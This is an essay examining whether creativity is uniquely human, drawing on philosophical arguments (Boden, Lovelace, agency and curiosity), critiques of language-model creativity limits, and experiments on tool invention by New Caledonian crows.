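# Is creativity uniquely human? Evidence from animals, machines and engineered living systems

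## What is being claimed when creativity is called uniquely human

Creativity is the capacity to produce ideas or things that are both new and valuable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) opens by distinguishing between calling a person, a process and a product "creative". Much of the disagreement over animals and machines comes from confusing these uses. Older writers mostly had great artists in mind. Plato had Socrates attribute the best poetry to possession by the Muses, and Kant considered artistic genius an inborn gift that follows no rules and that nobody can teach. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden thought creativity rested on everyday abilities such as perception, memory and self-criticism. If she was right, it makes sense to ask whether a crow, a computer program or a clump of cells could have some of it too.

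### New, surprising and valuable

Most psychologists use what they call the standard definition, under which something is creative if it is both original and effective. Runco and Jaeger set it out under that name in 2012, in a paper that Kim and Runco, in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, describe as still the most cited in its journal. "Effective" is used loosely to include useful, apt and correct. Both conditions are needed to exclude cases such as a random string of letters, which may be new but is worthless, and a good forgery, which has value but isn't new.

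Philosophers have disputed the requirement that a creative thing be valuable. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird imagine an elaborate torture device that kills its victims too quickly to torture them. It is no good to anyone, including its maker, but they think it could still be creative. Berys Gaut keeps the value requirement but asks only that a thing be good of its kind, which a torture device can be without being good. The dispute matters less for experiments, because experimenters nearly always set a task at which the subject can succeed or fail.

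In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden (2004) says a creative idea must be new, surprising and valuable. She imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The comparison is valuable because sleep repairs people as knitting repairs sleeves, and surprising because hardly anyone would put the two together. It lacks historical novelty, which belongs to ideas nobody has had before, because Shakespeare thought of it first. But it has psychological novelty because it is new to the girl. Boden thinks psychological novelty is the kind that matters for explaining how minds create, and any idea that is new to the world is also new to the person who has it.

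Boden recognises that we would give the girl less credit if an adult had been discussing the subject with her and had mentioned a few of the key ideas. Judging psychological novelty therefore requires some knowledge of what the maker had already encountered. For a laboratory animal, that means its training history. For a language model, it means training data that may include most of the public web and surely includes *Macbeth*, so the same line from a model would be very poor evidence of psychological novelty.

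Boden also sorts creativity into three kinds. The girl's remark about sleep is combinational creativity, which joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. If she next writes a limerick about a man who cannot sleep, and finds a joke in the rhyme scheme that the form always allowed but she had never noticed, that is exploratory creativity. She is searching inside what Boden calls a conceptual space, a style of thinking with its own elements and rules. If she then finds the limerick too restrictive and drops the rhymes, writing blank verse that still recognisably comes from the limerick, that is transformational creativity, because she has changed the rules to allow a poem that the old form ruled out. Lobachevsky did this on a larger scale when he dropped one of Euclid's axioms and arrived at a different geometry. Each kind is surprising for a different reason. The combination was improbable,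 the joke fit a form she thought she knew, and the rhymeless limerick had seemed impossible.

In a comment on Boden's essay for the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), the artificial intelligence researcher Alan Bundy doubted that the line between exploring and transforming is sharp. In his example, a rugby team that finds a new tactic within the laws of the game is exploring. The board that amends the laws is transforming the game, but it is also exploring a larger space of possible laws, guided by aims such as safety and a livelier match. On this view, the same act can count as exploration or transformation depending on which rules an observer has in mind. That is a problem for the claim that machines can explore but never transform.

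### Open-ended problems, foresight and James's definition

Adding a column of figures calls for no creativity, because an exact procedure leads to the answer. Some psychologists include this point in their definition of creativity. Slides from UC Davis (2015) list the standard two-part definition alongside one that adds a third requirement, that the task be heuristic rather than algorithmic, so the person has rules of thumb but no recipe. With an open-ended problem, such as "write something about sleep", nobody knows in advance which method will work or what form a good answer will take. Many problems fall in between. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes problems that have a correct solution but on which people get stuck because they keep trying obvious approaches that don't work. A puzzle box with food inside is like this, because the goal is clear but the solver has to find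 a way to reach it. Success on such a task is evidence of originality in finding means, but little evidence of whether the solver could decide what was worth doing.

Foresight means acting now for a future need or outcome that the actor represents in advance, rather than reacting to present cues. Packing an umbrella on a dry morning shows foresight, while opening it when the rain starts can be just a reaction. The American psychologist William James treated something close to foresight as the sign that a mind is present. His criterion in *The Principles of Psychology*, as quoted in *Introduction to William James*, is "the pursuance of future ends and the choice of means for their attainment". The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner argues that a creative idea has to arrive without foresight, since anyone who could see the idea coming would already have it. I think creativity is still compatible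 with foresight, because a person can foresee a need without foreseeing the idea that will meet it, as when an inventor foresees the need for a lighter bridge but has no notion yet of the design.

James is also the source of a definition that applies more readily beyond humans. In *Bioelectric networks*, the biologist Levin (2023) credits him with defining intelligence as a degree of ability to reach the same goal by different means. The definition doesn't require language, a brain or any particular material. To apply it, an observer picks a goal state, puts an obstacle in the way and watches whether the system gets there by another route. Levin's examples include the salamander, which regrows a complete limb wherever it is cut and stops growing when the limb is whole. A simple thermostat does much worse on this test because it can only switch the boiler on or off, so the room stays cold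 if the boiler breaks.

A weakness of this definition is that it requires neither novelty nor an advance representation of the goal, so a system could meet it by using old responses that evolution or a programmer gave it. A salamander that regrows a leg has solved a problem, but it may not have created anything. Cases where neither the system nor its ancestors can have met the obstacle before are more interesting, because a stored response is a less likely explanation.

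### How a built system produces something

"Non-born" describes systems that somebody built, as opposed to organisms that developed from a parent. A machine example is AARON, Harold Cohen's drawing program, which can produce thousands of pictures in a particular style. Galleries including the Tate have exhibited its work. A living example is the xenobot, a small self-moving body that researchers assemble from frog cells into a form no frog has had.

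Much of the recent machine evidence comes from language models. A language model is a neural network that predicts text, and Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, give a compact account of how it does so. The text comes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given all the tokens so far, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program draws one of them according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the steps:

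p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

During training, developers adjust the network until it gives high probability to the text in a vast collection. They then usually train it further by rewarding responses that people prefer or that meet another standard, such as correctness. After the words "sleep that knits up the ravelled", a model that has learned *Macbeth* will put nearly all its probability on Shakespeare's next word, "sleave". Developers can flatten the probabilities so that unlikely words appear more often, which produces more variety but also more nonsense.

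An agent is a language model in a loop. At each turn, a surrounding program gives the model the user's request, a summary of what has happened so far and the latest result from outside. The model writes some reasoning and then a command, perhaps to search the web or run code. The program carries out the command and includes the result in the next turn. The loop ends when the model writes an answer with no command in it. The network is the same next-token predictor, but the loop lets the agent respond to failures. If the code crashes, the error message becomes part of the next input and the agent can try something else. Franceschelli and Musolesi point out that this resembles a standard psychological picture of the creative process, in which a person generates a response, evaluates it and tries again if it fails.

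Evolutionary search needs no language. It begins with a set of candidate solutions, which might be images, molecules or the rules of a program. It changes them at random, scores the results, and breeds the next generation from the best. Boden observed that scoring the results is harder than producing the variation. In the art programs she described, a person picked the most pleasing images from each generation, because nobody could define aesthetic value clearly enough for a computer. Where people can specify what makes a result good, as in some searches for useful molecules, the program makes the selection. Even then, somebody had to decide what should score well, and a sceptic may fairly ask how much of the creativity came from that decision.

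### Four claims under one name

Someone who calls creativity uniquely human could mean that nothing else could ever be creative, or only that nothing else is creative now. They could also mean that other systems have only lesser kinds or degrees of creativity, or that those systems make creative products without being creative themselves. People shift between these claims during an argument, often without noticing, and evidence against one claim may not count against the others.

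The claim that only humans could ever be creative is about what is possible, so the failures of present machines lend it little support, and their successes may not count against it either. Boden describes opponents who would refuse to call a computer creative even if its music were as highly valued as Beethoven's Ninth, arguing that the machine has no consciousness or that the programmer deserves the credit. One creative non-human would refute them in principle, but they would not accept the example, so it is more useful to argue that creativity does not require the missing feature or that a non-human could have it. One much-discussed requirement is the agency condition, under which a product is creative only if an agent made it intentionally or is otherwise responsible for it. This condition mentions no species, so it limits creativity to humans only when combined with a further premise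 about who or what can be an agent.

The claim that nothing else is creative now is much easier to refute, because one good case would disprove it. The case would have to be something that works and is new to its maker, and the observer would have to rule out copying. With animals, the observer must also rule out associative learning, in which the animal learns which cues or actions bring a reward. If psychological novelty is enough, the standard is fairly low, and a bird that works out for itself a technique people already know would meet it. If the claim is about historical novelty, the observer has to search the record of what people have already done. Because the claim is about the present, a machine's failure two years ago is not evidence that machines fail today.

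The claim about lesser kinds or degrees of creativity fits Boden's advice to ask how creative an idea is, and in which ways, rather than whether it is creative. Franceschelli and Musolesi defend a version of this claim for agents built on language models, granting them combinational and exploratory creativity but not transformational creativity. They distinguish interpolation (working between known examples), extrapolation (going beyond them) and hyperpolation (leaving the dimensions in which the examples lie). When GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, derived a new formula in theoretical physics by spotting a pattern, they classified the result as extrapolation. They acknowledge that the creation of a new style of art or a new non-Euclidean geometry by such a system would count against their view.

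They expect no such thing at present because an agent chooses every step through a probability model of what humans have written. I find this argument weaker than it looks, because a probability model can produce sentences that nobody has written, and an agent that tests its attempts can keep the rare good one. The paper also allows that further training may push a model away from human habits, and rewards for correct answers could do that. It concedes that testing for transformational creativity may turn out to be impossible, which would make the claim as hard to support as to refute. Boden had already written in 2004 that a few programs transformed their own rules. Bundy answered that a human had written the rules for changing the rules, and so had done the hard part. Claims about degree are easier to test, because researchers can set people and machines the same task and compare the results.

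Mark Runco, who co-wrote the 2012 paper, defends the last of the four, creative products from an uncreative maker. In *Review of the “Hard Problem” of AI*, he rejects machine creativity largely because of the process behind the output. He had already argued in 2023 that the standard definition needed an update, and that authenticity and intentionality were the most useful additions for telling human creativity from artificial creativity. His position depends on this update because, on the common reading of the standard definition, a person or process is creative to the extent that its products are, so an uncreative maker could not make creative things. There were reasons to look past the product before machines put pressure on the definition, so the change need not be a retreat. As Franceschelli and Musolesi remark, shells and leaves can strike us as new, surprising and valuable, but few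 people would call the process that made them truly creative.

Evidence about the maker might refute this last claim, but better poems will not. Franceschelli and Musolesi find that present agents lack interest in the task for its own sake, lasting change from their own experience, and intention. A system that picked its own problems, and that worked differently a year later because of what it had made, would weaken the case on the first two. Showing that it had intention would still require an argument about what intention is. Whatever their force against language models, these objections do not carry over to animals such as crows, which want things and learn from what happens to them.

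## Arguments that only a certain kind of being can create

### Lovelace's objection and the test named after her

The argument that machines cannot create is older than the computer. In the 1830s the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, which would have run programs from punched cards, though he never managed to build it. Ada Lovelace saw that such a machine might do more than arithmetic. She also warned in 1842 that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what "we know how to order it to perform". The philosophers Stokes and Paul, in *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*, take her to mean that nobody can get more out of a program than its programmer put in. The argument then goes like this:

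1. A machine does only what its program directs.
2. Whatever a program leads to was already in the program.
3. To create is to originate something that was not already there.
4. So a machine cannot create.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing answered Ada Lovelace's objection that machines cannot originate anything. He wrote that machines often surprised him because he had not worked out carefully enough what they would do. He thought people overlooked this because they wrongly assumed that a mind that grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once. Euclid's axioms, for example, already implied Morley's theorem, which says that the lines dividing a triangle's angles into thirds meet, in adjacent pairs, at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Nobody noticed until 1899, and Frank Morley is credited with a discovery even though he added nothing to the axioms.

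Surprising people is weak evidence of creativity, since dice can do it too. Turing made a better point when he asked who could be sure that their own original work had not grown from a seed that a teacher planted. If a machine can't be creative because its program and inputs fix what it does, a person's genes and schooling might rule out human creativity for the same reason.

Lovelace's wording also fits modern systems badly. The developers of a language model write a training procedure, but none of them could write instructions for the poems it later produces. A defender of Lovelace can reply that the poems came from the people who wrote the training text. That is a fair suspicion, but it is now a claim about particular outputs, which a search of the training text can support or undermine.

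Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci turned the objection into a test in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001). They disliked the Turing Test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, because it rewarded builders for tricking the judges. Under the Lovelace Test, a machine has to produce something its designers cannot explain, by a process it can repeat, so that a hardware fault doesn't count. Lifeboat Foundation's *Machines with Minds?* stresses that the result must be something the programmer cannot explain even in hindsight, not just something unexpected.

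Whether a machine passes the test depends on what counts as an explanation. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts the shapes of proteins after training on about 170,000 known structures. Its developers can explain any prediction in general terms, because they know how the training adjusted the network. If that is enough, AlphaFold fails the test and so does everything else. But the philosopher Lindsay Brainard points out in *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation* that nobody can fully say which patterns AlphaFold relies on, or why it relies on those rather than others. If the developers have to explain that much, AlphaFold passes on easy proteins as well as hard ones, and a language model passes when it writes a routine weather report.

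Whether a machine's makers can explain its output is therefore not a workable criterion for creativity, because it depends on what the makers know. If researchers learned how to trace each of AlphaFold's predictions, AlphaFold would no longer meet the criterion, even though it had not changed. Likewise, a neuroscientist who explained how Beethoven arrived at a theme would not have shown that Beethoven was uncreative. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech dropped the criterion in Lovelace 2.0, his later version of the test. According to Slashdot's *Upgrading the Turing Test*, Lovelace 2.0 requires a machine to make something in a genre that people think demands human-level intelligence, within constraints that a human evaluator sets.

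### The agency condition

Suppose someone walking through a studio knocks over some paints, and the paints happen to form a beautiful and original picture. Berys Gaut, who devised the case, says this person has not been creative, because the picture was pure luck. The standard definition has no obvious way to exclude it, since the picture is both new and valuable. Paul and Stokes, in *Attributing Creativity*, conclude that creativity requires the right kind of process, and they think the right kind involves an agent. Their main argument is about praise:

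1. To call someone creative is to praise them.
2. Praise is appropriate only for those who are responsible for what they did.
3. Only agents are responsible in this way.
4. So only agents can be creative.

Critics who want to exclude machines usually add that agency is a capacity for intentional action, that intentional action requires mental states such as beliefs and desires, and that machines have no such states. Helliwell sets out this argument in *Creativity, Agency, and AI* but thinks it is less clear than it looks. In their 2021 essay for the Institute of Arts and Ideas, Paul and Stokes were also cautious, saying only that it was "not at all clear" that art programs are agents.

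Brainard goes further and asks what it takes to be responsible for a creative work. In May 2023 she asked ChatGPT for a sonnet about cheese and got a funny one. The philosopher Gary Watson holds that an action is an agent's own, in the sense responsibility requires, when it discloses what the agent stands for. The sonnet did not show that ChatGPT had a sense of humour or any fondness for cheese. Susan Wolf's account also requires the maker to be able to perceive and appreciate the world as we do. Wolf says that if astigmatism had kept El Greco from seeing what we see in his elongated figures, we should judge him differently, even though he painted them on purpose. ChatGPT falls further short of Wolf's requirement than El Greco would in that case, because it has never tasted cheese.

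In the preprint *Creativity Reconsidered*, Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) reply that a machine's output need not be an accident just because the machine intended nothing. They build on an example from Peter Langland-Hassan. When someone strums a guitar tuned to an open chord, the notes harmonise, and not by accident, although the guitar intends nothing. Training tunes a neural network in a similar way, and a songwriter's past may likewise shape songs that arrive without a conscious plan. Brainard anticipated part of this reply. Her houseplants grow towards the window neither by accident nor on purpose, and she doesn't think that makes them agents.

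Pearson and colleagues agree that tuning isn't enough, since a well-tuned machine might produce one good painting and then repeat it forever. They propose that creativity is an ability to produce new and valuable things repeatedly and not at random. On this view, an intention is good evidence of creativity but not a requirement. When a sculptor says what she is going to make and then makes it, we infer that she could do something comparable again, whereas the person who knocked over the paints could not. The proposal accounts for Gaut's case without mentioning consciousness, and researchers can look for signs of this ability, such as repeated success and adjustment to obstacles.

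It also suggests a reply to the argument from praise. People admire a racehorse for its speed without holding it responsible for its breeding. Calling someone creative doesn't presuppose responsibility if it expresses this kind of admiration, but it might if it gives credit, as a prize does. Ordinary speech seems to allow both uses.

Pearson and colleagues also cite common usage as evidence. They counted phrases in books and news articles up to 2022 and found that "creative AI" had become much more common, rising sharply in books from about 2017. This evidence is weak because some of those sentences may deny that AI is creative, as they acknowledge, and because the phrase can also mean AI used for creative work. A 2022 survey by Moruzzi, which they cite, partly counts against their argument. People rated artificial agents below humans on both agency and creativity, and the two ratings were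 positively correlated.

### Evolution as a creator with no agent

If only intentional processes can be creative, and evolution is not intentional, then evolution is not creative, however original and well adapted its products are. In *Creativity Without Agency*, Currie and Turner (2023) argue against the first premise using the example of ceratopsids, horned dinosaurs that evolved a great variety of horns and neck frills on one basic skull without anyone designing them.

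They find a biological counterpart for each of Boden's three kinds of creativity. Sexual reproduction combines existing genes in new ways, and bacteria pick up genes from one another. Natural selection explores a space of possible forms as a population gradually moves towards those that do better in its environment. Evolution also occasionally changes what is possible. For example, multicellular organisms could grow far larger than any single cell, and their cells could specialise.

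Mutation may be as blind as the spilled paint, but Currie and Turner argue that it is only half of the process, and that selection favours variants according to how they fare in a particular environment. Biologists and philosophers disagree about which half deserves the credit. *Causation, State Spaces, Evolvability, and Creativity in Evolution*, a 2023 talk, describes a long dispute over whether selection creates anything or is merely, in Stephen Jay Gould's word, a "headsman" that removes failures. That description fits a single generation better than a thousand generations, because survivors breed and later mutations alter bodies that earlier selection has already shaped. A frill can therefore build up from steps that would never have occurred together by chance.

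So new and effective designs do not need a designer, and it is a mistake to argue that a machine cannot produce them because it has no intentions. This does not settle whether evolution is creative. Currie and Turner accept that evolution has no goals or understanding and that nobody should praise it. They prefer a single concept of creativity that covers both evolution and inventors, but they allow for two, one that requires agency and one that does not, and admit that the choice is partly a matter of taste.

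They also suggest a more radical view, on which a process is creative if its products reward aesthetic attention. They acknowledge that a volcanic crater in New Mexico rewards such attention too. So would the picture made by the spilled paint, which the agency condition was meant to exclude. Their account of evolution as sensitive to its surroundings avoids this problem and is the better account.

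### The argument from curiosity

Brainard imagines two carpenters building dollhouses. One picks an ornate plan from a library book and follows every step. The other starts with a vague idea, tries things out and ends up with a house she could not have foreseen. Both houses are beautiful, but only the second carpenter was creative. The reason is Gaut's "ignorance principle", that nobody can be creative in making something if they already know exactly what they are aiming for and how to achieve it.

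Brainard, in *What is Creativity?*, treats creativity as a kind of successful exploration, which only agents can achieve. The argument from curiosity builds on that idea:

1. Creative work always yields something worth knowing or understanding that the maker did not already have.
2. Creative work is also an exercise of agency.
3. The agency must be directed at gaining that knowledge or understanding, since otherwise the link between the two would be a coincidence.
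4. To be motivated in this way is to be curious.
5. Present AI models are not curious, so they are not creative.

Brainard's evidence for the last step is partly that ChatGPT does nothing until someone prompts it, and partly that it said it had no preferences when she gave it a chance to show some. Its statement about itself is weak evidence, because developers train models in how to talk about themselves, and a model trained to profess curiosity would have done so. She wrote in the summer of 2023 and limited her claim to the models then available. Among other shortcomings, she mentioned that GPT-4 had no scratchpad for working through intermediate steps, which agents now have. But a scratchpad does not answer her deeper point that nothing a model learns matters to it.

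The weakest step in Brainard's argument is the claim that creativity requires curiosity. A bored copywriter who wants only to finish and go home might still hit on a brilliant slogan. Most people would call the slogan creative, and would say the copywriter was creative in writing it. Brainard could reply that the copywriter must have felt some curiosity, but she would then need a way to detect it other than the slogan itself. Curiosity may be a common cause of creativity without being part of what creativity is.

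Even if the argument succeeds, it would not show that creativity is uniquely human, because Brainard accepts that other animals are curious and says that curiosity does not seem to require great intelligence.

### What agents make and what they are

Franceschelli and Musolesi distinguish functionalist from ontological creativity. Functionalist creativity depends only on what an observer can see in the output, while ontological creativity also depends on the process, the maker and the maker's relations with its surroundings. They think agents built on language models have functionalist creativity, except its transformational form, but lack important parts of ontological creativity. On this division, the shells and leaves are creative in the functionalist sense, which is close to the two-concept view that Currie and Turner allow for.

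Franceschelli and Musolesi extend their case against transformational creativity to agents that write their own tools. An agent with fixed tools is limited to what its developers provided. They think an agent that can write new programs does not escape that limit, because the same language model writes them, and they infer that these tools can only fill gaps in what people have already conceived.

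That inference is no stronger for tools than it was for sentences. A long program can be new as a whole even when each choice in it is ordinary, just as evolution produced both bacteria and whales from DNA with the same four bases. This reply works even if no agent has transformed a field yet, because the claim at issue is that training on human text prevents agents from doing so.

Franceschelli and Musolesi argue that present models can derive theorems from premises but cannot invent an original premise to explain what they observe, a step philosophers call creative abduction. An experimenter could test this by giving a system observations that no known law covers and seeing what it proposes. Franceschelli and Musolesi also note that the most creative outputs tend to come from creative prompts, and that vague prompts tend to produce slop. Part of the credit for a striking result may therefore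 belong to whoever wrote the prompt. Comparing the result with the same system's output from a bare prompt would show how much the prompt contributed.

They do not think an agent that saves notes and tools learns as a person does, because the network that uses them remains unchanged by experience. This lack of lasting change may matter more for a career than for a single work, since a composer who could no longer form lasting memories might still write a good tune.

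They attribute the remaining gaps to a lack of consciousness. They say intelligence may be enough to do something creative, but being creative also requires sentience, at least under stricter philosophical definitions. Someone who rejects those definitions can therefore accept everything they observe about agents and still call the agents creative.

### Cropley's mathematical ceiling

In *The Cat Sat on the xxx?* (November 2025), David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation at the University of South Australia, applied the standard definition of creativity to the way language models produce text. He concluded that they cannot get past the boundary between everyday ("little-c") and professional ("Pro-c") creativity. ScienceBlog's *Why Machines Can't Match Our Wildest Ideas* reports his limit as 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a University of South Australia press release (2025), Cropley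 said that expert-level creativity would require a new architecture that could produce ideas "not tied to past statistical patterns".

A short calculation reproduces the figure. Let p be the probability that a model gives to the next word. Assume that the word's effectiveness equals p, because likely words fit the context, and that its novelty equals 1 − p, because unlikely words are surprising. Creativity requires both, so multiply them:

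C = p × (1 − p)

If the model gives "mat" a probability of 0.9 after "the cat sat on the", the score is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. A word with a probability of 0.5 scores 0.25, one with 0.1 scores 0.09, and one with 0.001 scores just under 0.001. The score peaks at a probability of 0.5, so no word can score above 0.25.

The argument wrongly assumes that effectiveness equals probability, although its arithmetic is correct. A common misconception can be a very likely continuation despite being false, and a correct proof can include a step that hardly anyone would have predicted. Suppose a model trained on everything in English before *Macbeth* gave Shakespeare's "sleave" a probability of one in ten thousand. The formula would give the word a novelty of 0.9999, an effectiveness of 0.0001 and a creativity of about 0.0001. It would rate the word as almost useless simply because nobody had used it that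 way before.

The formula p × (1 − p) never exceeds 0.25, whether a person or a machine chose the word, so it would limit Shakespeare's score too. It cannot show that people do better than machines unless human work gets its effectiveness score in some other way, such as from readers. In that case, readers should score machine work too.

The result also depends on the unit being scored. If a passage has 100 words, each with a probability of 0.5, every word gets the maximum score. But the passage as a whole has a probability of 0.5¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so its score is practically zero.

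The assumption causes the largest error when a system searches through many outputs and checks them. If a model has one chance in a thousand of proposing a correct and unusual solution, the formula gives that solution a score of about 0.001. But if the model makes 5,000 independent attempts and a reliable checker discards the wrong ones, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. A solution that passes the check is still improbable, so its novelty is 0.999 by Cropley's kind of measure. Since it is known to work, its effectiveness is 1 and its score is 0.999.

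Search also has limits. If the chance of success were one in a trillion, 5,000 attempts would almost certainly find nothing. Search also needs a good way to check results, which exists for machine-made proofs but not for poems. Stranger text may well tend to make less sense when a system produces a single output and nothing checks it. But that tendency doesn't set an upper limit, and it matters little for a system that can discard its failures.

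### Lived experience and having something at stake

Many people doubt a machine's poem about grief because they think such a poem should come from someone who has grieved. The psychologist Keith Holyoak (2026) defends a strong form of this view. He argues that human creativity depends on emotion and subjective experience, which no non-biological computer can ever have. He connects creativity with autonomy, which includes choosing one's own goals, and with authenticity, meaning self-expression that comes from an individual consciousness.

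Holyoak mentions the neuroscientist Geoffrey Jefferson, who argued in 1949 that a machine would not equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. Turing replied the following year that, by this standard, the only way to know that anyone else thinks is to be that person. He suggested questioning the sonnet's author about the choice of words, as an examiner might. This reply is somewhat less convincing now because language models are trained on a great deal of what people say about poems, so a fluent answer from one is weaker evidence of feeling than the same answer from a human stranger.

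Holyoak's conclusion also needs the premise that only living things can have experiences. Brainard agrees that present AI is not creative, but she doesn't rely on this premise. She points out that brains and computers obey the same physical laws, so an artificial system that does what a brain does is not obviously impossible. Even if the premise were true, it would not single out humans. Brainard quotes Christine Korsgaard on the joy that animals take in a patch of sunlight, which suggests that animals have experiences even if they don't write poetry. The goal-directed tissue that Levin describes is also alive, though that does not establish that it feels anything.

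A more modest version of the argument concerns what audiences want. In *Artificial Intelligence, Creativity, and the Precarity of Human Connection*, Brainard (2024) cites Kazuo Ishiguro's 2017 Nobel lecture, which described stories as one person telling another how life feels and asking whether it feels the same to them. A writer who does this risks being misunderstood or ignored, while a model faces no comparable risk. Brainard worries that relying on AI for creative work will weaken people's connections with one another, because such work discloses less of the person behind it.

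Simon Colton, a computer scientist, imagines a company whose program writes 10,000 symphonies in an hour, each of which experts would call a work of genius if a person had composed it. He predicts that the classical music world would take little interest. He may be right, but that would show that listeners care who composed the music, and the symphonies could still be creative. The argument is also much weaker outside the arts, since mathematicians don't consider an author's feelings when they judge a proof.

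### Which disputes evidence could settle

Lovelace's objection and Cropley's ceiling both imply that machines will not produce certain things, so a counterexample could refute either one. A machine would refute Lovelace's objection by producing something valuable that was in neither its program nor its training text. A language model would refute Cropley's ceiling by producing work that professionals in the field, without knowing its source, judged to be as creative as their own. Evidence could also count against Franceschelli and Musolesi's claim about transformational creativity, but less clearly, because, as Bundy pointed out, the line between exploring and transforming is blurred.

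The argument that creativity requires lived experience can be tested only in part. If writers must have felt grief to write well about it, readers who do not know which poems a machine wrote should find the machine's poems about grief worse than human ones. But if the claim is that a poem cannot be creative unless its author has feelings, however good the poem is, comparing poems cannot refute it. The argument from curiosity is also only partly testable. Researchers can observe whether a system looks for information that nobody asked it to find, but they have no agreed way to tell whether the information matters to it.

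The agency condition is mostly about what "creative" means. Two people could agree on every fact about how ceratopsid frills evolved and still disagree over whether evolution was creative, because one uses the word to give credit and the other to describe a way of producing new things. Evidence can still show whether an animal or a machine succeeds repeatedly, adapts when something blocks it and does more than repeat what it has learned. Someone who reserves "creative" for responsible agents would need another word for a system that did all this, but would have no reason to deny that it did.

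## Animal experiments on invention and planning

Animal researchers have tested two parts of the claim that creativity is uniquely human. In experiments on invention, an animal has to find a method that nobody has taught it, usually by making a tool. In experiments on planning, it has to take or store something now that will be useful only later. Researchers can see what the animal does but have to infer why, so they mostly disagree about which simpler explanations an experiment leaves open.

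### The crow that bent a wire

*Shaping of Hooks in New Caledonian Crows* (Weir, Chappell and Kacelnik, 2002) describes an experiment in an Oxford laboratory in which two crows, Betty and a male, had to choose between a hooked wire and a straight one to lift a small bucket of meat out of a vertical tube. On the fifth trial the male took the hooked wire away, and Betty bent the straight one into a hook and pulled up the bucket. The researchers then gave the pair only a straight wire. In seven of 17 trials, a bird dropped the wire into the tube and could not get it back. Betty made a hook and got the food in nine of the other trials, and the male got it with the straight wire in one. Betty usually tried the straight wire for about 15 seconds before bending it. She then wedged one end in sticky tape, or held it in her feet, and pulled the other end sideways with her beak.

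The result was striking because Betty seemed to have little relevant experience. She had used ready-made hooks but had not seen anyone bend one, and her only known contact with pliable material was an hour with pipe cleaners a year earlier. But she had hatched in the wild, and in 2002 researchers had seen very little of what wild crows do with their tools.

For *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows* (2016), Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues later watched 18 wild-caught crows make 85 hooked tools from plant stems. Ten deliberately bent the shafts. Most held the stick underfoot and pulled with the bill, but one wedged it upright in a hole and pulled the shaft sideways, as Betty had done. These stems are springy, so a crow has to bend them well past the shape it wants, and the same vigorous pull puts a sharp bend in garden wire.

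Betty may therefore have applied an old routine to a new material. Rutz and colleagues do not claim to have proved this, and accept that she may also have understood something about the task. They point out that a simple control would have been to give her the same wire in a task that did not require bending. If she had bent it anyway, habit would be a more likely explanation for her hooks. A follow-up makes a single fixed habit less likely. In *A New Caledonian crow (Corvus moneduloides) creatively re-designs tools* (2006), Weir and Kacelnik gave her aluminium strips that she had to bend for some tasks and unbend for others. She managed both, although she developed her techniques over many trials and could have learned from her mistakes.

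Rutz and colleagues think rooks now provide the better evidence. In 2009, a team led by Nathan Emery gave rooks Betty's task and found that they also bent wire into hooks, according to the University of St Andrews' *Tool-bending birds prompt ‘clever crow’ rethink*. Nobody has seen wild rooks use tools to find food, so an inherited habit of bending tools probably doesn't explain this. But they might bend twigs when they build nests, which researchers had not yet checked.

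Children find the same task surprisingly hard. *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?*, a study of cockatoos, reports that children up to the age of five failed it and that most did not succeed until they were eight. Sarah Beck and colleagues found in 2011 that young children rarely invent the hook but readily copy one, so they evidently have the dexterity to make it and can understand its use once somebody shows them. Failing this task doesn't show that a five-year-old who makes up stories is uncreative, and an animal's failure at one puzzle is equally poor evidence that it cannot create. Betty's success doesn't show that she was more creative than a five-year-old either, since she belonged to a species that makes hooked tools in the wild.

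### Crows that built a longer tool

A stronger test would require a tool that wild crows are not known to make. *Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows* (von Bayern, Danel and colleagues, 2018) describes such a test. Eight wild-caught crows first used long sticks to push food out of a transparent box. The researchers then replaced the sticks with short pieces, some hollow and some thin enough to fit inside the hollow ones. No single piece was long enough to reach the food. After handling the parts for roughly four to six minutes, four of the crows pushed two pieces together and used the longer tool to get the food. The other four kept poking with pieces that were too short.

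The classic comparison is with Sultan, a chimpanzee in Wolfgang Köhler's experiments about a century ago. Sultan joined two pieces of bamboo to reach some bananas, and Köhler thought that this sudden solution showed insight. But von Bayern and colleagues point out that Sultan had handled the bamboo for over an hour, and that a person had shown him the hollow end by poking a finger into it. They also object that calling the sudden change in behaviour "insight" doesn't explain it.

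Von Bayern and colleagues think it unlikely that the crows joined the pieces by accident. New Caledonian crows have an inherited tendency to poke sticks into holes, so a bird looking for food might have joined two pieces this way and then noticed that it was holding a longer stick. But the food was in plain view in the box, and the crows pushed the parts together slowly and firmly instead of probing with quick movements. Once they had joined two pieces, they took the longer stick straight to the box. Before their first success, the four birds made 0, 3, 7 and 10 unrewarded attempts. Food cannot have reinforced these attempts, but seven or ten of them might have taught a bird how the parts fit together.

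In a later test, the experimenters put the food within reach of a single short piece in half of the trials. The crows started with a joined tool in 79% of the trials that required one and in 29% of those that did not. All four birds did so more often when they needed a joined tool, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. Finally, the experimenters supplied pieces so short that two joined together would not reach the food. Mango, one of the three crows tested, made working tools from three and four pieces. The other two never tried to add a third piece.

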